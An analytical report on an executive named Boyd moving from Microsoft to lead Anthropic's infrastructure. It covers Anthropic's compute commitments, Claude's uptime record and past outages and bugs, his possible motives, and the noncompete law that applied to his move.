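The newest total for Anthropic's commitments is $900.9 billion, from an amendment to the S-1 dated 10 November 2026. It covers purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

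Press reports gave much lower figures in October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left the total blank, so readers had to estimate it. Forlini estimated $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026) estimated roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Global Data Center Hub attributes the difference to how Anthropic divided its commitments. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, and it added about $245 billion of obligations over the following months. These add up to $832 billion, but the measures overlap, so the sum isn't reliable. The filing's main table also excluded an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031.

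Anthropic may not pay all of the $900.9 billion. An amendment a few days earlier had put the total at $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion depended on conditions or came with a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to get out of. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it includes at least $121.3 billion for Google and $110.0 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Payments are due only as the suppliers deliver, so they are delayed if a datacentre is late.

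The next year matters more to Boyd's work than 2045 does. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, about four times its annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because not all of the money is for compute and some payments will count as costs in other years. Even so, his teams will have to bring new capacity into service much faster than in their first months under him.

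### When Anthropic becomes its own cloud

Anthropic wants to rely less on cloud providers, which need chips for their own AI products and might serve themselves first. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated datacentres that partners run for it. The first opened in 2026. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, and Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending.

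Direct probably changes Boyd's job more than any other item here. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, Amazon's staff maintain the network, replace broken machines and supply the software that starts new ones. In a Direct datacentre, partners look after the building and its power, but Anthropic is presumably responsible for much of what lies between the building and the model. After his years at Microsoft, Boyd has more experience of this work than most people at a frontier lab.

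He will also have to plan for hardware that Anthropic hasn't chosen yet. The company says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Its equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and datacentre agreements run for 20. A site could go through four generations of chips in that time, and each would need new kernels, new checks that Claude's behaviour hasn't changed, and a way to move customers across without interrupting the service.

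## Has Claude become more reliable since he joined?

Claude has become somewhat more reliable since Boyd joined. By Anthropic's own figures, the Claude app and the API (which customers' software uses to reach Claude) had about 40% less downtime in the summer of 2026 than in the first three months of the year, before he arrived. Claude Code improved much less. It's hard to say how much of this was Boyd's doing, because Anthropic was also getting a lot of new compute at the time.

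The Decoder wrote that Anthropic hired Boyd to fix its infrastructure, while Patil said it was to meet record demand. These reasons largely overlap, because many of the problems arose when demand grew faster than Anthropic could prepare for it. The problems were also urgent. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to go on paying for its compute.

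### What had gone wrong before April?

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, attributed much of the growth to Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers, and revenue is only a rough measure of load, since prices change and some requests cost far more to serve than others. Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability* reported that downloads of the mobile app jumped 55% in one week in March, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

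Claude's reliability problems had started earlier, though, when three overlapping bugs made its answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the history of each bug.

The first was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of its Claude Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (small pieces of text) at once. From 5 August, its software sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users could get poor answers for a whole conversation. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

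On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the servers that run Claude on Google's TPU chips. A change meant to speed up the model sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Claude might include a Thai word in its answer to an English question, or write code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The compiler fault, which made the system drop the most likely next token, had a longer history. Claude calculated its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token would disappear from the list. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround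 had also been masking a fault in a shortcut that found the most likely tokens without sorting all of them. With certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which was slightly slower.

All three bugs could have occurred with 100% uptime, because the servers kept responding and uptime doesn't measure the quality of responses. Anthropic's quality tests were too noisy to catch the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read to investigate. The company promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service, so this part of the repair began about half a year before Boyd arrived.

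The failures of early 2026 were more ordinary ones, in which requests failed. On 21 January, users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had errors and slow answers for 86 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributed the problem to "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand", and engineers fixed it by adding machines. Anthropic therefore had chips available that afternoon, so either its forecast for this model was wrong or it noticed the shortage too late. It said it would improve its monitoring.

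March was worse. Several versions of Claude, including the flagship Opus models, went down for several hours early in the month. The following week, routine maintenance slowed the main application database so badly that people couldn't sign in to Claude Code. On 26 and 27 March, a network fault in Anthropic's cloud infrastructure disrupted communication between parts of the system that serves the models. This caused intermittent errors until engineers moved the work to healthy machines.

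Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, explained that fault in a Hacker News discussion, timpera's *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (2026). When another user asked whether there was a general trend behind the outages, he named "the unprecedented growth that we've seen". He wrote that engineers would normally have time to rebuild a system before traffic outgrew it, but Anthropic sometimes had to do this on the live service. This is an employee's account, and blaming growth flatters the company. The explanation fits the January shortage well but the database failure less well, since careful maintenance shouldn't take down a service of any size.

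### Twenty hours in ninety days

Anthropic reported API uptime of about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). That amounts to about 20.5 hours of downtime, compared with 2.2 hours for a service with 99.9% uptime, a common target for business software. The institute, which advises datacentre operators, called Anthropic's figure substandard for enterprises.

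Outages are concentrated, often at the worst time, so 20.5 hours of them is more disruptive than the average of about 14 minutes a day, which most people could tolerate if it were spread evenly. *What Complex Failure Modes at Anthropic and X Reveal*, by Hicks and Collins, reports Hicks's observation that Claude's problems tended to cluster when European and American working hours overlapped.

Boyd was at Anthropic for at most about three weeks of those 90 days, so the figure mostly describes the service he inherited.

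### His first months

Claude continued to have problems in April. Hicks and Collins of ThousandEyes, Cisco's internet monitoring business, examined three incidents from Boyd's first week. On 8 April a fault affected one model, Sonnet 4.6. On 10 April several models returned errors while Opus kept working, which suggests that Anthropic runs Opus on separate machines. On 13 April people couldn't log in, although the models were working.

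Hicks and Collins suspected that these incidents were connected to the release of Sonnet 4.6. That looks doubtful, because Anthropic's incident log lists errors on that model on 21 March, so it had already been in service for weeks. Their more general point, that Anthropic often can't add capacity quickly, is stronger. An ordinary website can rent more servers within minutes when traffic rises, but chips for inference are scarce and expensive.

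A larger outage followed on 15 April, eight days after Boyd announced his new job. The API recovered within minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026), but the Claude app stayed down, and users who weren't already logged in to Claude Code couldn't use it. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) put the whole incident at 2.9 hours. On 28 April the app went down for 78 minutes, and Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) also recorded login errors for API and Claude Code users.

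#### The Claude Code complaints

Meanwhile, programmers had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. A senior AI executive at AMD, the chip company, called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic at first suggested that nothing was wrong. On 23 April it published an engineering post that traced the decline to three changes, which Nolan summarized:

| Date | Change | Effect |
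|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" to speed up answers | Claude thought less about each task |
| 26 March | An update contained a bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning | Claude seemed forgetful, and users reached their limits sooner |
| 16 April | A new instruction capped Claude's text at 25 words between uses of its tools | Code quality fell measurably |

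Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three by 20 April, and said the API was unaffected. It also reset subscribers' usage limits as an apology.

Many users suspected that the cause was a shortage of compute, and that Anthropic was quietly making Claude worse to ration what it had. In an internal memo obtained by CNBC, OpenAI's revenue chief encouraged this idea by saying that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" in not securing enough compute. Anthropic has said that it never deliberately degrades its models.

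The critics had a point about two of the changes. Less reasoning and shorter messages both save compute, whatever the motive, and a company with plenty of chips would have had less reason to try them. The March bug doesn't fit the theory, since it used up customers' limits faster and so probably increased Anthropic's compute use. Outside tests didn't settle the matter. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Veracode, another security company, found flaws in 52% of the coding tasks it gave the new Claude Opus 4.7, almost the same rate as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1. But Veracode may have tested the models directly, in which case it would have missed faults in the Claude Code software.

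These changes are weak evidence of Boyd's effect, good or bad. Anthropic made two of them before he arrived, and all three were decisions or mistakes in a product that his teams probably didn't control.

#### Limits on use

Anthropic was also rationing Claude openly. In late March it lowered subscribers' usage limits at peak hours. In April it tested a version of its $20-a-month plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new sign-ups. "Our infrastructure has been stretched", the company told Nolan, "particularly at peak hours". This kind of rationing doesn't reduce uptime, because the status page counts the service as working normally even when customers have reached their limits and can't use Claude.

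The SpaceX deal let Anthropic loosen these limits in May. For heavy users, this was perhaps the biggest improvement of Boyd's first months, and it came from buying compute. It's unclear how far Anthropic has changed the limits since. Customers who reach a limit can buy credits to continue, but this occasionally fails. On 2 December, delays in crediting purchases left some people locked out after they had paid. The incident lasted 74 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026).

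### Before and after

Anthropic's status page gives uptime for the previous 90 days, so versions from different dates can be compared over equal periods. Anthropic (2026) published the first set of figures below on 31 March, a week before Boyd's announcement. The set published on 10 June covers 25 days before he joined and 65 days after, and the set published on 26 August covers only days after he joined. The hours of downtime are 100% minus the uptime, multiplied by the 2,160 hours in 90 days.

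| Product | 1 January to 31 March | 13 March to 10 June | 29 May to 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app (claude.ai) | 98.89% (24.0 hours down) | 98.82% (25.5 hours) | 99.36% (13.8 hours) |
| Claude API | 99.04% (20.7 hours) | 99.17% (17.9 hours) | 99.46% (11.7 hours) |
| Claude Code | 99.27% (15.8 hours) | 99.02% (21.2 hours) | 99.38% (13.4 hours) |
| Claude Console | 99.31% (14.9 hours) | 99.33% (14.5 hours) | 99.87% (2.8 hours) |

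Between the first period and the last, downtime fell by 42% for the app, 44% for the API and only 15% for Claude Code. The Console, the website where developers manage their accounts, improved most, though it probably matters least. Even in the last period, the API was down for more than five times as long as 99.9% uptime would allow.

Most of the improvement came after early June, as the app and Claude Code were slightly less reliable in the middle period than in the first. Anthropic's incident log has the same pattern, with 24 incidents in the last 15 days of March, 27 in the 15 days to 10 June, and 15 in the 15 days to 26 August.

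Claude still had outages that summer. On 23 June, users around the world got errors and timeouts from the API for about an hour. ThousandEyes' *Claude Outage Analysis* (2026) found no network problems at the time, which suggests that the fault was inside Anthropic's service. On 14 August, an invalid security certificate kept some customers from opening the status page for a few hours. On 24 August, errors on several models lasted nearly three hours.

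#### Why other counts disagree

Other trackers give much lower uptime, mainly because they count differently. On 24 August, canivibe's *Is Claude (Anthropic) down?* gave 98.15% uptime for the API and Claude Code together, or 40 hours of downtime in 90 days. Status pages commonly count a partial outage as 30% of its length. If Anthropic's does too, the 11.7 hours of downtime it reports for the API could represent up to 39 hours in which some requests were failing, which would account for nearly all of the difference.

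APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?* put Claude's uptime at 85.33% on 23 October, as if it had been down for 13 days out of 90. The page also counted 44 days with an incident, and treating each of those days as 30% lost gives exactly 85.33%. A 19-minute fault would then count as more than seven hours of downtime. The site's figure for a typical incident, 71 minutes, is more useful.

None of this undermines the comparison in the table if Anthropic used the same method from March to August. But Anthropic's engineers still decide what to post on the status page and how serious to call it. ThousandEyes found that on 13 April the page lagged behind what users were experiencing.

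#### The autumn

The improvement seems to have continued after August. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* (2026) counted 33 API incidents in April, 30 in May, 40 in June, 41 in July, 18 in August and 8 in September, then 7 in the first 24 days of October. Pingoru began tracking in April, so it has no figures from before Boyd joined.

Its incident counts are safer to use than its hours. By its measure, the API had an open incident for 51% of June, but IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Anthropic posted its suspension of two models on 12 June as an incident, and such a notice can stay open for weeks even though nothing has broken. The counts also include some odd items. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which covers all of the company's products, lists a faulty Windows update and a problem with Google's app store among September's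 incidents.

Large outages have continued. On 29 September everything failed for about an hour, and Anthropic warned that some messages sent in that time might not have been saved. On 23 November, requests to most Claude models returned errors. Engineers applied a fix within 20 minutes, but IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that the whole incident lasted 78 minutes.

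### How much of this is Boyd's doing?

The uptime figures can't isolate Boyd's effect because too much else changed at the same time. Isolating it would require knowing how Claude would have performed in the summer of 2026 with the same chips and customers but someone else in his job.

The improvement is more impressive because demand kept rising. Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter would be $68 billion over a full year, more than twice the April rate. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices or costlier models, but the system was almost certainly doing far more work in August than in March. But Mowshowitz read the S-1 as showing that growth slowed in the third quarter. Slower growth would have given engineers the time that Palcuie said they lacked in the spring, regardless of who led them.

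New compute probably explains much of the improvement. Anthropic orders capacity far ahead, so most of what arrived that summer under its regular contracts had been ordered before Boyd joined. The exception was the SpaceX chips, which it agreed to take only in May. Uptime began to improve at about the time those chips should have been entering service. Boyd's teams probably had to get them running quickly, so he may deserve some of the credit even if the chips account for most of the improvement.

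Many other people were working on reliability, some since long before April. Anthropic made Patil chief technology officer after the outages of 2025, and Palcuie was recruiting reliability engineers in February. An engineer who joined that spring might have needed a few months to become useful, and a project to split an overloaded database can take longer. Some of the summer's gains must have come from work already under way when Boyd arrived.

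His own changes would also have taken time to show. A new head of infrastructure can tighten the rules for releasing software within weeks, but reorganizing teams or rebuilding a login system takes months. Pingoru's count dropped by more than half in August, his fourth full month in the job. His first decisions might have begun to matter around then, but the new capacity would have been taking effect at the same time.

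Any improvement since he joined may also be partly chance. Companies tend to hire for a job like this after a bad stretch, and a bad stretch is partly bad luck. January to March included a network failure and botched database maintenance. After a quarter like that, the next one is likely to be better even if nobody changes anything.

Dividing Pingoru's total hours by its number of incidents gives an average of about 1.1 hours per incident in April and 1.4 in September. Incidents became much rarer but no shorter. More capacity would have this effect, because it prevents overloads but doesn't speed up repairs to a broken database. More careful software releases, which Boyd could have introduced, would also have this effect. The numbers are small and the method is crude, but there is no sign that Anthropic got faster at fixing problems. The most likely explanation is that extra compute produced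 most of the improvement in Boyd's first six months, and that his teams' main contribution was to get it running.

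## Why might a senior Microsoft executive choose Anthropic?

Boyd said Anthropic's models and its commitment to its mission drew him to the company. He may well have meant it, but he may also have had other reasons. Anthropic's share price more than doubled between February and May 2026, and the job let him run a frontier lab's own systems. There isn't enough public evidence to rank these motives.

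### What Boyd said

In his post of 7 April, quoted by CRN, Boyd praised Anthropic's "absolute leading models" and "a culture that is committed to their mission". He wrote that Claude Code's impact over the previous six months, and particularly the last two, showed what was possible. He also wanted to help bring "Powerful AI" to the world in a way that benefits everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likes to use that term for very capable future systems.

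Boyd was in a good position to judge the models. He had sold OpenAI's models for years and Claude for a few months, and could see how customers used both. But he didn't have to leave Microsoft to work with Claude, since his own group offered it through Foundry.

At Anthropic he could also use models before their release. In June he wrote that he had been telling people "I'm working in the future", because he had been using Fable 5 for two months. Haranas quotes him calling it "a step change forward". He apparently started using it around the time he arrived, so it can't have been a reason for his move unless Anthropic showed it to him while recruiting him, but he could have expected early access to new models.

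A departing executive who writes posts like these wants to stay on good terms with former colleagues, and a new head of infrastructure also has engineers to recruit. In his farewell, as quoted by GeekWire, Boyd joked that one of his children, asked at six to name the three branches of government, had listed Microsoft first. He called his work on language models the most exciting chapter of his career but did not say why he was leaving.

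*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks recruits to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei said that after hearing it five times, the other company "gets really sick of it". There is no sign that he asked Boyd to do this. Still, few people mention stock as a reason when they announce a new job, so we can infer very little from Boyd's silence about money.

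### How much did the mission matter?

Anthropic's mission has some legal force because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic gives that purpose in its S-1 as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". An executive who cared about that purpose would have a reason to prefer Anthropic to an ordinary company.

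Others doubt how much the company would give up for safety. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had given up his equity to leave the company, told Axios in September that under pressure to race "you have to cut corners". But his decision to give up equity also suggests that Anthropic had attracted at least one person who put principle ahead of money.

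Boyd's earlier public remarks don't help much in explaining his move. In his talks for Microsoft he mostly discussed cost, reliability and what customers needed, as one would expect of someone selling a cloud service. He could have cared a great deal about the risks of AI without bringing them up there.

By August, Amodei was worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. An earlier Axios story by Mills (2026), also titled *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic had begun asking candidates a blunt question about money. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) described the question as asking what they would do if the stock fell to zero. This can't be a very effective filter, since any candidate can guess the right answer, but it shows that Anthropic's leaders thought money was drawing some people in. It isn't known whether anyone asked Boyd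 a similar question in the spring.

### Ten million dollars of stock

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, about two and a half times as much (Quartz, 2026). The company announced the second valuation on 28 May, when it raised $65 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026).

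Suppose an executive received $10 million of Anthropic stock at the February price and kept all of it. Investors paid the February and May prices below for preferred shares, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Reported valuation | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $259.14 | $380 billion | $10 million |
| 28 May | $589.01 | $965 billion | $22.7 million |
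| 18 November | $83, probably after a stock split | $1.5 trillion | About $32 million, if the split was ten for one |

If the grant had grown as fast as Anthropic's valuation, it would have been worth $25.4 million in May. It grew more slowly because Anthropic issued new shares, so each existing share represented a smaller part of the company. Forge lists about 163 million of the May shares at $20.93 or $50.48, far below what other investors paid. These probably went to investors who had earlier lent Anthropic money that they could convert into stock at a fixed price.

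The November figure is less certain. By then the company had about ten times as many shares as the May price and valuation imply, so it had probably split each share into ten. The $1.5 trillion valuation is also hard to reproduce. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives share counts from the amended S-1 that imply a value of about $1.3 trillion at $83 a share, even including employees' options and unvested stock. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) reports that the market value reached nearly $1.8 trillion in early trading.

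Microsoft shares could not realistically have matched Anthropic's rise from 12 February to 28 May, which would have required a 127% gain in 15 weeks. Microsoft was worth roughly $3 trillion in February, so that gain would have taken it to nearly $7 trillion, well above the $5.12 trillion that Apple, then the world's most valuable company, was worth in November. A more ordinary 10% fall or rise would have left the executive with $9 million or $11 million.

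#### What Boyd may have received

Boyd's pay isn't public, including the size of his grant and the price at which Anthropic set it. The disclosures that reporters took from the S-1 concern the seven founders, whom Anthropic pays almost equally, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Several things could make Boyd's gain smaller than the one in the example.

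Boyd joined on 7 April, between the February and May funding rounds. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so the company may already have been valuing its stock above the February price. If it used a price halfway between February's and May's, $10 million of stock would have grown to only $13.9 million by 28 May.

The value of an executive's equity also depends on its type. Anthropic has given its staff both restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive with options to buy $10 million of shares at the February price would have gained $12.7 million by May, after subtracting the $10 million needed to buy them. Employees also usually get common stock, which appraisers tend to value below the preferred shares that investors buy.

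Employees at technology companies commonly earn, or vest, their stock over four years, and receive none until the end of the first. On that schedule, Boyd would get his first Anthropic shares in April 2027, after the public sale. He probably also gave up unvested Microsoft stock when he resigned, though Anthropic may have compensated him for it.

Boyd's stake is hard to estimate from averages for Anthropic's staff. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts employees' stock at about $232 billion at the sale price, or $44 million each. But people who joined early hold far more than recent hires, and at least 400 of them hold $100 million or more. If the total includes the founders, whose stakes Fore puts at about $19.9 billion each, everyone else averages about $18 million. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*,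 reported that Anthropic also spends more than $100,000 per employee per month, so Boyd's package was almost certainly large.

#### What he could have known in March

Boyd had to decide before anyone knew the May price. By March he could see that investors had paid $56.09 a share a year earlier, $140.97 in September and $259.14 in February, more than four and a half times the price 11 months before. A candidate for a senior job would have expected stock to be a large part of the offer, and might have hoped that Anthropic would go public.

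He could also have lost money. Anthropic was still private, so he couldn't count on being able to sell his shares, and it needed enormous sums for compute. Microsoft's stock was much safer, and he could sell it once it vested. After 17 years there, many of them as a senior executive, he was probably already wealthy, and another $10 million may matter less to someone in that position than what he does all day.

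### A lab's own systems

Anthropic offered Boyd work that he could only partly do at Microsoft. His group had mostly served models finished by other companies' researchers, while another team ran Microsoft's AI supercomputers. At a lab, infrastructure engineers can talk to researchers who are still designing a model. If a planned feature would make Claude slow on one kind of chip, the engineers can ask for a different design before the lab spends months training the model.

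An AI company can also design datacentres for its own work, as Anthropic is doing with those Fluidstack is building for it. A cloud provider has to build for thousands of customers with different needs, so it can't tune everything to one family of models.

In some ways, though, his old job was bigger. His group was responsible for many products and managed GPU clusters for other Microsoft teams, so he already had experience with internal users who were training models. He almost certainly manages fewer people now, since his old group of about 1,500 would be more than a quarter of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in November.

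Whether the move was a step up depends on what Boyd wanted. An executive who judges a job by headcount or the number of products would probably have stayed at Microsoft, but one who wanted to work more closely on building frontier models had a good reason to leave. Boyd's enthusiasm for early access to Fable 5 fits the second motive better, though he wrote about it after he had moved, when people tend to emphasize the benefits of their choice.

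### A new boss above him

Boyd may also have been unhappy with his position at Microsoft after Parikh became his boss in January 2025. Long-serving executives sometimes leave when a company gives an outsider a job they might have wanted, but there's no evidence that Boyd wanted this one.

It isn't clear that reporting to Parikh put Boyd further from the top of Microsoft. His group had previously been in Guthrie's division, so Parikh may have replaced a layer of management instead of adding one. At Anthropic, Boyd probably reports to Patil, the chief technology officer, who presumably answers to Dario Amodei or his sister Daniela, the president. That would put one person between Boyd and the top, the same as under Parikh.

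He also stayed for almost 15 months under the new arrangement and may have become president during that time. Someone who felt pushed aside might have left sooner, but might equally have waited for stock to vest or for the right offer.

### Why not another lab?

Boyd made two decisions, to leave Microsoft and to join Anthropic. A motive can explain one much better than the other.

| Possible motive | As a reason to leave Microsoft | As a reason to pick Anthropic over another lab |
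|---|---|---|
| Better models | Moderate: Microsoft sold Claude too, but didn't build it | Strong, if he thought Claude was the best |
| Mission | Moderate | Strong, if he believed in it |
| Stock | Strong | Moderate: other labs also offered stock |
| Running a lab's systems | Strong | Weak: other labs have similar jobs |
| A new boss | Weak | None |

If Boyd wanted only a job at an AI lab with valuable stock, OpenAI could presumably have offered one. He had worked with its models for years, and it was worth more than Anthropic until the May funding round, though hiring him from Microsoft, such a close partner, might have been awkward. His stated reasons better explain why he would prefer Anthropic, since they are about what he thought was special about it. He may also have expected Anthropic's stock to rise faster, which was a reasonable bet by then. It isn't publicly known whether he had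 another offer.

Infrastructure people from other companies also moved to Anthropic. Udinmwen described a run of Google veterans joining by October, and Microsoft's reorganization can't explain their moves. The simplest explanation for the whole group is that Anthropic was growing quickly, needed their skills and could pay for them in stock. Discontent with Microsoft is therefore less necessary to explain Boyd's move, but this doesn't show whether the work or the money attracted him, because Anthropic was offering both.

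## How could he move to a company that is Microsoft's partner, customer and competitor?

Boyd was probably able to join Anthropic because Microsoft chose not to stop him. In April 2026, Washington State, where he had moved for Microsoft in 2011, still let employers use noncompetes to bar highly paid staff from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. Microsoft had kept noncompetes for its senior leaders, but enforcing one would have meant a fight with Anthropic, which buys Azure capacity and supplies models for Copilot. No news outlet seems to have reported a dispute over Boyd.

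### What the two companies buy from each other

Much of the relationship dates from 18 November 2025, when Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a three-way deal. Anthropic (2025) said it had committed to buy $30 billion of Azure compute and to contract for up to a gigawatt of additional capacity. Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft would also offer three Claude models through Foundry and keep Claude in its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot. *Anthropic's Claude becomes the first leading language model available from all three* pointed out that the companies didn't disclose whether any of the investment was optional or depended on Anthropic's performance.

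The purchase has since grown. Sean reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 of 2 November 2026 lists minimum spending with Microsoft of $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033. The increase may come from the additional capacity mentioned in 2025. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can cancel any block that Microsoft hasn't delivered. The period has just begun, so Boyd's teams probably haven't used most of this capacity yet.

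The minimum averages about $6.7 billion a year, which *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put at about 2.1% of Microsoft's revenue. It also found that Microsoft doesn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings with the securities regulator. Microsoft would miss the income but doesn't depend on it.

Microsoft also owns shares in Anthropic, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The shares probably carry no votes, since Anthropic describes the holders of its nonvoting stock as "primarily strategic business partners". If so, they gave Microsoft no formal say in whom Anthropic hired. Still, Microsoft gains a little if Boyd makes Anthropic more valuable.

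Microsoft also pays Anthropic for Claude. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying for Anthropic's models, although Microsoft already had OpenAI's. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna told The Information, as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Software now sends each Copilot task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

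Microsoft was still adding Claude to its products seven months after Boyd left. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that European organizations would be able to use Claude under Microsoft's arrangement for keeping their data in Europe. Six days later, Microsoft began adding Claude Fable 5.2 to two Copilot products, according to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026). Microsoft also plans to turn Claude on by default for British Copilot users from 9 December, according to Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026).

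### Where they compete

Microsoft and Anthropic often compete for the same customers. A company that wants an AI coding assistant can buy Claude Code from Anthropic, or it can buy GitHub Copilot from Microsoft and choose Claude inside it. Anthropic earns something either way, but with Copilot, Microsoft bills the customer and can later suggest a different model. The two companies also compete in office work, where Anthropic sells Cowork, an agent that connects to Microsoft's office software, and Microsoft sells Copilot Cowork.

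Microsoft also builds models that could replace Claude. It presented seven at its developer conference in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's $965B IPO Filing, Microsoft Declares Independence* (2026), a post on a personal blog. They included MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), and MAI-Code-1, for programming. If one of these models can do a Copilot task well enough, Microsoft doesn't need to pay Anthropic to have Claude do it. The two companies also compete for chips, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival.

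Anthropic was Microsoft's competitor as well as its partner, so a noncompete, if Boyd had one, would probably have covered his move.

### Could Microsoft have enforced a noncompete?

Washington's noncompete law, in force since 2020, voids noncompete agreements for anyone who earns less than a threshold that the state adjusts every year. For employees, the threshold is $126,858.83 in 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). A Microsoft president surely earns many times that. Above the threshold, the law presumes that a term longer than 18 months is unreasonable, as Fennemore explains. An employer that wants a longer term must show by clear and convincing evidence that it needs the extra time.

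On 23 March 2026, about a week before Boyd's farewell post, Washington Governor Bob Ferguson signed a near-total ban on noncompetes. It takes effect on 30 June 2027 and will void existing agreements as well as new ones. Lawsuits filed before that date will stay under the current law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noncompete Saga Continues*. The ban did little for Boyd. A one-year noncompete would expire in April 2027, almost three months before the ban begins. The ban would shorten an 18-month noncompete by a few months at most, and only if Microsoft hadn't already sued.

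Microsoft's own policy on noncompetes didn't protect him either. In June 2022 the company dropped them from its US employment agreements and promised not to enforce existing ones. GeekWire's *Critics of non-compete agreements see progress in Microsoft policy change* explained that this mattered most to experienced engineers, who earned too much for the state law to protect them. But *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives* (Pannoni and Coleman) listed an exception for "Microsoft's most senior leadership (Partners and Executives)". Boyd was a corporate vice president by then, so the exception almost certainly covered him.

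Whether Boyd signed a noncompete isn't public. He probably did, because Google (2005) said Microsoft required employees to sign a one-year noncompete, and he joined only four years later.

California law would have protected him much better. The state has refused to enforce noncompetes against employees since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed elsewhere. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states with bans.

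Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, but Boyd's new place of work isn't public. If he moved there, he could have asked a California judge to declare the agreement void while Microsoft asked a Washington judge to enforce it. California's 2024 law doesn't resolve that conflict, because a Washington court may not treat it as binding.

Whatever Boyd had signed, Microsoft doesn't seem to have made him wait before joining Anthropic, since he had little or no break between the two jobs. It may have let him start but limited what he could work on, as a court once did with another Microsoft executive.

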